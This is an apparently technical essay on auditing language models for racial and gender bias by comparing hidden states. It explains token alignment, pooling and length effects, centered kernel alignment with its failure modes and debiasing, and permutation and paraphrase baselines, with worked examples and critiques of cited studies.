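Suppose "Emily" is one token and "Lakisha" is two. Pairing tokens by position then matches the second token of "Lakisha" with the token after "Emily", and mismatches every later token too. The word "income" might be paired with a colon. The resulting distances would be large and unrelated to race. Counting back from the end of the prompt pairs the tokens after the name correctly, although they are still one position further from the opening instruction in the "Lakisha" prompt.

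The name itself is still hard to compare because "Lakisha" spans two tokens. The hidden state at the first token cannot represent the whole name, since the model has not yet processed the second. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models combine the tokens of a word at its last token, in the early and middle layers. The last token of "Lakisha" is therefore the natural one to compare with "Emily". In the earliest layers, though, that token's hidden state may still represent only a fragment of the name, so part of the distance there could arise because the model has not finished combining the tokens.

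Some researchers avoid the mismatch by making only edits that keep the number of tokens the same. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, replaces each name with an opposite-gender name of the same token length. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also preserves token length so that activations line up by position.

Restricting a race audit to single-token names would exclude most Black women's names and keep an unrepresentative few. Nayeem and Rafiei found that, among fairly common names, 64.8% of those associated with White men were a single token for at least one of the 12 tokenizers they tested, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. A list of single-token names would also transfer poorly between models, since 23,095 names were a single token for at least one tokenizer but only 4,052 were for all 12.

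Another solution is to match parts of the prompt by their role. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) define spans of tokens with similar meanings across examples, so that prompts of different lengths can still be compared. In the mortgage prompts, the name would be one span and the income another. The auditor still has to pick one token from each span or average over the span. For written reasoning, which rarely lines up, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) cuts each text into ten equal segments.

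Token count still affects the model when positions are paired correctly. *Nichelle and Nancy* compared names by the wrong answers they led BERT to choose in questions about social situations. The patterns of wrong answers nearly always distinguished names with different token counts, even when the names were associated with the same race and gender. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. An auditor can report results separately for pairs with equal and unequal token counts, to see whether the apparent effect of race depends on the difference in token count.

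### What an average over the prompt loses

Averaging over the prompt avoids the need to pair tokens but dilutes local changes. If one token out of 100 changes, the average moves only a hundredth as far as that token did. For small changes, cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the movement, so the distance can be 10,000 times smaller. In the film audit, averaging gave distances about 870 times smaller for gender and 1,260 times smaller for race than comparing the edited words did.

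Part of that reduction may come from the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that a massive activation there can make its hidden state hundreds of times larger than the others. If the first token's state has length 500 and the other 99 each have length 1, the first contributes a vector of length 5 to the average, while the rest together contribute less than 1. The first token comes before the name and is identical in both prompts, so it pushes the cosine towards 1, and auditors who average should leave it out.

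Movements in opposite directions can also cancel when token vectors are averaged. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) point out that texts with quite different token vectors can have the same average. For example, a text with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) averages to zero, as does one with (0, 1) and (0, −1). They scored this loss of information from 0 to 1 on pairs of Wikipedia texts, and it averaged 0.396 for BERT but only 0.018 for a version trained further to produce text embeddings. Such training usually reduced the loss but increased it in one model. The low scores may not carry over to the general-purpose models that auditors study.

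Max pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, which preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that max pooling worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. However, max pooling is more sensitive to outliers, which is a serious weakness in models with massive activations.

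Averaging over tokens is more useful for text the model generates than for the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They tested whether captions of similar images had similar hidden states. Averaging over the 128 generated tokens gave better agreement than any single token. Averaging over the prompt was no better than using one of its late tokens, probably because the hidden states of early tokens are computed without the tokens that follow. In a counterfactual pair, the tokens before the name have identical hidden states in both prompts, so including them in the averages makes the prompts look more alike.

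### Why averages of longer texts look more alike

Averaging also makes cosine similarity depend on the number of tokens in each prompt. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives this by applying the previous section's two-part model to single tokens. Each token's vector has a shared part of length M and an individual part of length r, and the individual parts are independent and average to zero.

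Averaging n tokens leaves the shared vector unchanged. The individual parts are roughly at right angles to one another, so their sum has length r√n, and dividing by n leaves r/√n. A longer text therefore has an average closer to the shared vector. For two unrelated texts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/n₁)(1 + ρ/n₂)), where ρ = r²/M².

It rises with either length, although the texts have nothing in common beyond the shared vector.

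In Mitra and Kumar's synthetic setting, the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the shared vector has length 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The individual part is then about √4,096 = 64 long, and ρ is 40.96. Two unrelated 100-token texts score 1/1.4096, or about 0.71, while a 100-token text and a 50-token text score about 0.62. Because the vectors are random, this gap comes from the difference in length rather than content.

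Euclidean distance has the same weakness. The shared vector cancels, but the distance between the two averages is r√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which is about 9.1 for the two 100-token texts and 11.1 for the unequal pair.

### Tests on code and translations

Mitra and Kumar then looked for the effect in the kinds of comparison that published studies make. Earlier work had suggested that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and computed "Python proximity", which is how much more similar a solution was to its Python version than to the versions in other languages. The length ratio (the shortest version's token count divided by the longest's) explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in this score across four code models. Adding syntax tree depth and the share of tokens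 in common explained almost nothing more.

In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in similarity between 442 English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for 428 English sentences and their German translations. Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing averaged cosines with CKA, which the next section covers.

These correlations make length a serious confounder, but they don't establish the proposed mechanism. Length could also correlate with real differences in content, for instance if some problems need much more elaborate code in Java than in Python. The paper attributes Python's apparent closeness to its short token sequences, but the formula gives shorter texts lower similarities. The formula can explain why Python looks closer to the other languages on problems where the Python version is relatively long, but not why it would look close to them on average.

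### The effect is largest at low anisotropy

The paper describes the effect as growing in proportion to anisotropy, which it identifies with ρ. But ρ is the individual energy divided by the shared energy, so it falls as anisotropy rises. Two single tokens have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + ρ), which makes it possible to calculate the length effect for any level of anisotropy:

| Cosine of two single tokens | Texts of 100 and 100 tokens | Texts of 100 and 50 tokens | Difference |
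|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.411 | 0.092 |
| 0.024 (synthetic setting) | 0.709 | 0.624 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.036 |
| 0.60 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.99990 | 0.99985 | 0.00005 |

The difference vanishes when there is no shared vector, because unrelated texts then score 0 at any length, and when the shared vector is overwhelming, because they then all score nearly 1. For these text lengths, the difference peaks at a single-token cosine of about 0.013. At a cosine of 0.60, roughly the baseline that Ethayarajh found for single words in GPT-2's early and middle layers, halving one text's length would lower the score by only 0.003. The derivation starts by assuming that the shared vector is much longer than the individual part, but in the synthetic vectors the shared vector has length 10 and the individual part has length 64.

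Such a small difference can still explain most of the variance if the scores vary little for other reasons. When ρ is small, the cosine distance is about ρ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2. Halving one length therefore increases the distance by half, even if the similarities are very close to 1. Rescaling the scores, as described in the previous section, would make this difference visible again.

Removing part of the shared vector increases ρ, whereas Mitra and Kumar suggest that reducing anisotropy weakens the length effect by reducing ρ. If a partial correction lowered the single-token cosine from 0.60 to 0.024, the difference in the table would grow from 0.003 to 0.085. Only nearly complete removal, for example by centring on a suitable reference set, would bring it close to zero.

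### When length matters for counterfactual pairs

For two versions of one mortgage application, the length effect is negligible, and dilution is a much bigger problem. The length formula assumes that the parts of the texts are independent, so it doesn't apply here: the tokens before the name have identical hidden states in both versions, and those after it have very similar ones. Even if it did apply, a name like "Lakisha" that adds two tokens to a 100-token prompt would change the score only from 0.709 to 0.711.

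Wording and length are more likely to affect the score when comparing texts that the model generates, because these texts can differ in most of their words and greatly in length. With the synthetic values, two unrelated 200-token letters would score 0.83, while a 200-token letter and a 100-token letter would score 0.77. Real letters would probably score differently, because the tokens within a letter share a topic and are not independent.

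An auditor can compare the score with the score for unrelated letters of the same two lengths, or cut both letters to the same number of tokens. If the model consistently writes shorter letters to Lakisha than to Emily, that is a finding about how it treats applicants, so the auditor should record the lengths before cutting.

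## Centered kernel alignment and where it fails

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of hidden states, and is high when prompts with similar hidden states in one table also have similar hidden states in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to find corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures had failed to do. In a bias audit, CKA can reach its maximum of 1 even when changing the name in the prompts changes every decision.

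### Building the score from two tables

Let X be the table of hidden states for the Emily-type prompts, with one row per application and one column per coordinate. Let Y be the same table for the Lakisha-type prompts, with the applications in the same order. The auditor first centres each table by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column.

The next step is to form a table of similarities among the prompts, K = XXᵀ, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of rows i and j of X. The corresponding table for the other name is L = YYᵀ. With 1,500 applications, each table is 1,500 by 1,500, however many coordinates the hidden states have.

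Finally, the auditor treats K and L as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine similarity between them:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The sums run over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. An equivalent formula for this measure, called linear CKA, is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function (a kernel), but Kornblith and colleagues found that the alternative they tried gave similar results in most experiments.

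For a small example, take four applications that are average except in one respect. The first has a high income, the second a low income, the third a good credit score and the fourth a poor one. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, which track income and credit. With the name Emily, the states are (3, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1). Each column averages 2, so the centred rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and K is:

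| | High income | Low income | Good credit | Poor credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Poor credit | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Now suppose income has no effect on the model's states when the applicant is called Lakisha, so the first two states both become (2, 2). After centring, those two rows are zero. L matches K in the four lower right entries and is zero everywhere else. The products of matching entries of K and L sum to 4, and the squared entries sum to 8 in K and 4 in L. CKA is therefore 4/√32, or 0.71.

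### Changes that leave the score the same

Rotating or reflecting all the rows of a table does not change CKA, because it preserves every dot product. Multiplying the whole table by one number doesn't change it either, since the number cancels in the division. Most other invertible linear maps do change CKA. For example, multiplying only the income coordinate by 10 in one copy of the Emily table lowers the score between the two copies from 1 to 0.71.

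Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between tables whose rows are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are at least as many coordinates as prompts. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, such a measure would be useless. They also argued that how much the data varies along each direction, relative to the others, carries information, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components.

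CKA ignores rotations and reflections, which makes sense when comparing two networks. In a bias audit, however, both sets of hidden states come from the same network, whose next layer responds to particular directions. Suppose changing the name from Emily to Lakisha gives a high-income applicant the hidden state that a low-income Emily would get, and vice versa. This change is a reflection of the income coordinate, so CKA is 1 even though a higher income now counts against the applicant.

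### A constant shift disappears in the centring

Many bias audits look for an effect that is the same for every applicant. Suppose changing the name adds one vector v to every hidden state, so that yᵢ = xᵢ + v for each application i. The average row then moves by v as well, and centring gives

yᵢ − ȳ = (xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄.

If changing the name adds the same vector v to every hidden state, the centred tables are identical, so CKA is exactly 1 however large v is. But if the model's approval margin is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector w, the shift changes every margin by w·v, which could turn every approval into a denial.

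The mean difference vector detects this shift completely, since it equals v. It misses the example in which the model ignores income, because the two shifts, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), cancel. The two measures therefore complement each other, but an auditor also needs the average distance within pairs to catch the reversal:

| Effect of changing the name | CKA | Length of mean difference vector | Average distance within pairs |
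|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (5, 0) to every hidden state | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Removes the effect of income | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverses the effect of income | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CKA is useful for the second kind of change, in which the edit alters the distances between applications, but it falls only slightly when the change is small. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove that if Y = X + E, with both tables centred, CKA falls below 1 by at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖. The bound depends on the square of the change, so halving a small change cuts the drop to roughly a quarter. In the four-application example, weakening the effect of income by 10% gives a CKA of 0.995 and weakening it by 5% gives 0.999, and an auditor could easily mistake either value for no difference.

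Usama and Chang used CKA to study system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. They compared hidden states with and without each of 20 system prompts, in 17 models and on 100 queries, using one row per token. With prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, CKA fell below 0.95 in 50.3% of layers on average. With safety instructions, it fell below 0.95 in only 7.3% of layers, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts.

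But at every layer, a simple classifier could identify the category of the system prompt from the difference between the hidden states with and without the prompt. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% across the 14 smaller models, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety instructions without restructuring their computation in response.

The same results would appear if a safety instruction added roughly the same vector to every token's state. A classifier could easily detect that vector, while CKA would stay near 1. The paper does not test this explanation, but it cites evidence that a single direction in the hidden states controls whether a model refuses a request. A shift along that direction could have a large effect on refusals without lowering CKA.

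The same objection applies to the paper's comparison of restrictive safety prompts with the instruction "You have no restrictions". Their CKA profiles across layers had a correlation of 0.997, and the paper infers that the two kinds of prompt engage near-identical pathways. But adding v and subtracting v would also give identical profiles, since CKA is 1 in both cases.

Usama and Chang tested whether the layers with low CKA matter, using coding queries and measuring the fraction of output lines that looked like code. In the three largest models, replacing the states of the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt changed this fraction by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the five least affected layers. This shows that low-CKA layers matter for formatting, but the test did not examine whether a shift in a high-CKA layer affects refusals.

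### One outlier can push the score to 0 or to 1

CKA multiplies dot products together, so a row's influence grows with roughly the fourth power of its length. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some rows move and others stay. They took a centred table X, made a copy, left a subset S of the rows in place and moved all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

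[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √γ.

Here ρ is the share of rows in S, m is the average of those rows, and the denominator of the second factor is the average squared length of all the rows. The last factor contains the participation ratio γ, which measures how many directions share the variance. It equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is 1 when one direction holds all the variance and d when d directions share it equally.

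If S is a single row of typical length, the limit is about √γ/(n − 1) for n rows, or 0.007 with 1,500 applications and γ = 100. Because CKA centres each table, moving every row but one has the same effect as moving that one row the opposite way. One malformed prompt that is far from the rest in only one of the two tables could therefore bring CKA close to 0, even if the other 1,499 pairs were identical.

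Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial and real data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. They then took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 training images and moved a subset in a direction that did not cross class boundaries. CKA quickly dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but the image had to move much farther.

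Some sensitivity to moving a subset of points is useful to an auditor. If changing the name shifts only applicants with poor credit, CKA can detect that, though it would miss the same shift applied to everyone. But as the classifier example shows, the drop in CKA depends on how far the points move, not on whether the move affects a decision.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA scores of their choosing. They started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate, computed CKA between every pair of its layers, and trained it further towards the chosen scores while penalising changes in its outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar and 85.4% after they made them look dissimilar. They also arranged the scores so that a plot of them resembled a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network trained to make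 all its layers look similar, a group of points from one class had moved far from the rest, much as in their theorem.

These experiments used image classifiers, and classifiers with similar accuracy can still give different answers on some images. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied, and they did not intend to discredit CKA. They recommend caution when nobody knows how a model was trained. This matters to an auditor because a developer could in principle train a model to score well on a published similarity test.

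An outlier that appears in both tables has the opposite effect. Suppose the model represents only income for Emily and only credit for Lakisha. The centred rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) in one table and (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) in the other, and CKA is 0. Now add a fifth application whose hidden state is the same in both tables, with the value R in a third coordinate that is 0 for everyone else. After centring, this row adds 0.64R⁴ to the numerator and to each sum of squares, so

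CKA = 0.64R⁴ / (0.64R⁴ + 4).

The score rises from 0.14 for R = 1 to 0.93 for R = 3 and 0.9994 for R = 10, although four of the five applications still have nothing in common across the two tables. Davari and colleagues cite a real case in which a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the later layers of large image networks.

Coordinates with very large activations can also distort CKA. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models of very different ability, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, which scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a mathematics test. CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99. They traced the high scores to a few coordinates with massive activations, and recomputed CKA without the largest 1% of coordinates in each model (20 of 2,048 and 25 of 2,560). This changed which layers looked most alike, and CKA between the two last layers was only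 0.38.

### Unrelated data can score 0.89

Every row has a positive dot product with itself, so the diagonal entries of K and L are positive even when the two tables are unrelated. The products of these entries inflate the score.

Suppose both tables contain independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for n prompts and d coordinates. A diagonal entry is a sum of d squares and comes to about d. An off-diagonal entry averages 0 and has a variance of d. In the numerator, the n diagonal products contribute about nd² and the others cancel on average. In each sum of squares, the diagonal contributes nd² and the roughly n² other entries contribute n²d. The expected score is therefore about

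nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d).

With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, unrelated data would have a CKA of 0.89, so a CKA of 0.95 would be only about halfway between that baseline and a perfect match.

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the inflation. The same argument with unequal variances replaces d with the participation ratio γ:

| Number of prompts | Expected score, 4,096 equal directions | Expected score, γ = 50 |
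|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 1,500 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 25,000 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

The right column is probably closer to real models, but real models differ greatly from one another. Li and Subramani report that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without such activations need hundreds of components. If a single component holds 90% of the variance, γ is at most about 1.2 and the inflation almost vanishes. But CKA then depends almost entirely on that component, and the calculation is unreliable if the component comes from a few extreme tokens.

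Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the inflation on brain recordings, which typically have few samples and many measurements. They compared people's brain responses to photographs with the hidden states of two image networks shown the same photographs, then shuffled the brain responses so that each was matched to the wrong photograph. Shuffling did not lower ordinary CKA for magnetic recordings (MEG), and lowered it only slightly for fMRI scans. Without the shuffled control, the scores would have looked like evidence that the networks process images as people do.

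The correction they recommend, debiased CKA, removes the diagonals. It starts from the dot products, sets the diagonal to zero and replaces every other entry aᵢⱼ with

aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

It then takes the cosine between the two corrected tables as before. The result can be negative and ranges from −1 to 1.

If we shuffle the rows of a copy of the Emily table and compute CKA between the original and the copy, ordinary CKA averages 0.67 over all 24 possible orders, while debiased CKA averages exactly 0. With only four applications, an individual debiased score can still be far from 0, and here each one is either 1 or −0.5.

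In Murphy and colleagues' tests, debiased CKA was near zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI scans, and it reproduced the known pattern that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of image networks. It showed no match for the MEG recordings, though Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing or more data might change that. The same shuffled control in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), with 25,000 samples, gave a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that correcting ordinary CKA against scores from shuffled data gives nearly the same result as debiasing.

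Debiasing corrects only for the number of prompts. Two representations that differ by a constant shift or a reflection still score exactly 1, and very large rows and columns still dominate the score. Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can reduce ordinary CKA to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.1.

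Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out two further problems with the debiased score. First, it is a ratio of unbiased estimates, which is not itself unbiased, though they found this effect small. Second, a larger error arises when researchers record only some of a system's units, as with electrodes in a brain. With 200 units sampled from each of two perfectly matched systems whose participation ratio is 300, their formula gives an expected score of about 0.40 instead of 1. The formula assumes that the two samples contain different units. An auditor with access to the weights can avoid this error by recording every coordinate in both runs.

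### CKA on clean and altered prompts

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare a model's hidden states for a text before and after an edit, which is close to the purpose of a bias audit. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, typing errors, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They then cut both versions of each passage to 128 tokens and compared them layer by layer in GPT-2, with each token's hidden state as a row in the matrices that CKA compares.

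Because outliers can distort CKA, they removed the five coordinates with the highest variance in the clean text from both tables. This is a sensible precaution in GPT-2, where a few coordinates dominate. It should also shrink rows that are extreme only in those coordinates. The choice of five is arbitrary, though, and the discarded coordinates may contain part of the effect, so an auditor who removes them should report the scores with and without them.

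CKA generally fell as the edits became heavier. It was lowest for random characters and typing errors and stayed relatively high for shuffled tokens. However, only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens the same. The other four edits can change it, and then the later rows of the two tables no longer correspond. Cutting both texts to 128 tokens makes the tables the same size but doesn't realign the rows. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the scores for these four edits combine changed tokenisation with changed representations.

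The shape of the table also affects the score. For unrelated data with 128 rows and the remaining 763 coordinates, the isotropic formula gives 0.86. The real figure is probably lower because GPT-2's hidden states have fewer effective dimensions, but the study used the ordinary score rather than the debiased one. In a mortgage audit, using one last-token state per application solves the matching problem, because a longer name doesn't shift the rows. The auditor can also add rows by writing more applications.

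### Should CKA be the default?

Mitra and Kumar propose CKA as the default for comparing representations, in place of the cosine between averaged hidden states. Their best evidence is that, for Python proximity in CodeLlama-7B, text length and two other features explained 72% of the variance in the cosine-based score but only 13% of the variance in the CKA-based score. The relationship between length and the score also changed sign. CKA does not average over tokens, so it avoids the mechanism that makes an averaged cosine depend on length.

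However, the paper describes CKA's invariances incorrectly. It says that no invertible linear map affects CKA and gives the removal of a shared vector as an example, but later says that CKA is invariant to rotation and not to translation. Under Kornblith and colleagues' definition, centring makes CKA invariant to translation, while stretching one coordinate, which is an invertible linear map, changes it. An auditor who follows the paper's recommendation could therefore use CKA to look for a shift shared by all the representations, which it cannot detect.

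There is also reason to doubt Mitra and Kumar's calculation. They report an older statistic, the RV coefficient, as a separate measure, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to it. On the same programs, the three features explained 30% of the variance in one measure and 13% in the other, and length had opposite signs in the two. Either the two calculations used different tables or at least one departed from the standard definition. The paper's formula for CKA has no explicit centring step, which may be one source of the discrepancy.

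The score for Mistral-7B most needs explaining. For the translated sentences, Mitra and Kumar used one row for each token that appeared in both texts, and found an average CKA of 0.9997 for both English–French and English–German. They take this as evidence that the model's representations of different languages converge, but several features of the calculation could produce such a score without any convergence.

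One problem is having too few rows. The study accepted sentence pairs with as few as three tokens in common. In 4,096 dimensions, three unrelated random points almost always form a nearly equilateral triangle, so CKA is close to 1 for any two such sets. The formula d/(n + d) gives 0.999 for three rows and 0.998 for ten. Mitra and Kumar's own test on random vectors has the same weakness. CKA did not vary with length in that test, but with about 100 matched rows the formula puts it near 0.98, even though the vectors have no content in common.

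Missing centring is another possible cause. If the calculation did not subtract the shared vector, it would add that vector's squared length to every entry of both tables, which would push the cosine between them towards 1.

A third hypothesis is that one outlier token dominated both tables. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text. Nothing comes before it, so its hidden state is identical in the English and French runs, and massive activations often occur there. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Mixtral-8x7B, from the same developer as Mistral-7B, some massive activations move to this marker when it is present. If Mitra and Kumar's matching counted the marker as a shared token, it would correspond to the huge row in the five-application example, where a shared row 12 times as long as the others raises the score from 0 to 0.9997.

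*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found that an early token can do the same to averaged cosines. The closest test with CKA is the Qwen3 comparison by Yang and colleagues, but they removed coordinates rather than tokens and did not study Mistral-7B.

The results on code complicate all three explanations. CodeLlama-13B scored 0.997 and CodeLlama-7B scored 0.65 on the same programs. A small number of shared tokens or a missing centring step should have raised both scores. Outlier tokens could explain the gap if they fell on matched rows in the larger model but on unmatched rows in the smaller one, since an outlier in only one table lowers CKA. Mitra and Kumar did not examine this possibility either.

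Saturation also weakens the evidence that CKA is independent of length in Mistral-7B. Length explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA there, but the scores hardly varied. If an identical marker or the small number of rows kept them near 1, they would show little relationship with length or any other property of the sentences.

Anyone with the model's weights could test these explanations by recomputing the score with explicit centring, without the first token, and with the debiased estimator on sentences that have enough tokens in common. Another check would be to pair each English sentence with the translation of a different one. If the mismatched pairs also scored 0.9997, the original score would not be evidence that Mistral-7B represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

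## Baselines for judging whether a difference is large

Pairing each English sentence with the translation of a different one gives a simple permutation null, the scores obtained when the correspondence between paired items is randomly broken. This tests whether two sets of hidden states are related at all. An auditor who changes an applicant's name usually wants to know instead whether changing the name affected the model's internal processing more than an irrelevant edit would have. Answering that requires a placebo baseline, the internal divergence produced by edits such as paraphrases or swaps between two names of the same group.

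### Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives a procedure for calibrating any similarity score against a permutation null. Suppose an auditor has hidden states for 500 applications under the name Emily and the same 500 under the name Lakisha, and wants to calibrate the CKA between the two sets of hidden states.

1. Compute the observed score, s. Say it is 0.95.
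2. Shuffle the rows of the Lakisha table, so that each Emily application lines up with a random Lakisha application, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the observed one. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores. Say it is 0.90.
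4. Rescale the observed score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ. Here the calibrated score is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5.
5. Compute p as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1). If no shuffled score reaches 0.95, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

If the tables are unrelated, the true row order is no different from any shuffled order, so the observed score is equally likely to be at any position in the sorted list, and so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The 1 in the formula for p counts the observed order, which keeps p above zero.

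In the paper's tests, using the average shuffled score instead of τ also brought scores for unrelated data to about zero. For cosine similarity, that average is essentially the random-pair baseline, because shuffling pairs unrelated prompts.

The argument requires the rows to be interchangeable. If the auditor wrote 500 applications by filling in 50 templates, applications from the same template resemble each other, and an unrestricted shuffle breaks up those groups as well as the pairs. The paper's remedy is to shuffle only within groups or shuffle whole groups.

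### Counterfactual pairs almost always beat the shuffled scores

The two prompts in a counterfactual pair share nearly all their text. Emily's application for $300,000 will therefore resemble Lakisha's application for $300,000 more than it resembles another applicant's request for $90,000, however the model treats the names. As a result, the observed similarity score will be higher than every score from shuffled pairs, and the p-value will be as small as the test allows.

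A shuffling test can reject the null even if the model treats the two names very differently. Suppose income and credit score are uncorrelated across 1,500 applications, and a model represents both for Emily but only credit score for Lakisha. CKA is 0.71, as in the four-application example, and averages about 0.001 after shuffling, so the test overwhelmingly rejects the null.

Much weaker relationships also pass this test. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared language models with image models on 1,024 images and their captions. The similarity was significant for all 204 model pairs, mostly at p ≈ 0.002, the minimum with 500 shuffles. If networks trained on different kinds of data always pass, two runs of one network on nearly identical text will too. For an audit, the test is mainly useful for catching mistakes, because a counterfactual pair that fails it probably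 has misaligned rows.

### Wider models and longer searches raise the score

Calibration is more useful for comparing scores across models of different widths. For unrelated data, CKA's expected score is about d/(n + d), which rises with the number of coordinates d. The threshold from the shuffled scores also rises with d.

Width also inflates scores when the tables are related. The paper proves this for two Gaussian tables that share part of their signal. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of rows stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the tables get wider. Measures based on neighbours largely avoid this problem. If the score is the fraction of each row's 10 nearest neighbours that are the same in both tables, unrelated data with 1,024 rows scores about 10/1,023, or 1%, at any width.

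Searching many layers also inflates the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers in real models are similar, so the inflation is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage.

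To correct for this, the auditor runs the same search on the shuffled data. For each shuffle, the auditor applies one random order to all layers, recomputes every comparison and keeps the maximum. The auditor then compares the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima. In the paper's simulations, this method kept scores for unrelated data stable from 2 layers to 128, but calibrating each comparison separately before taking the maximum did not keep them stable. Correcting for width and search also lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

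### Paraphrases as a placebo

Yang and colleagues argued that every edit combines an attribute with the words that express it, and they measured how much change ordinary rewording produces. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. The target edit reversed all the gendered words. For the placebo edit, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each question.

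An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase, or roughly 137 and 130 questions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.04). So gender had a detectable effect on the larger model, but a paraphrase alone would produce most of the changes seen after the gender swap.

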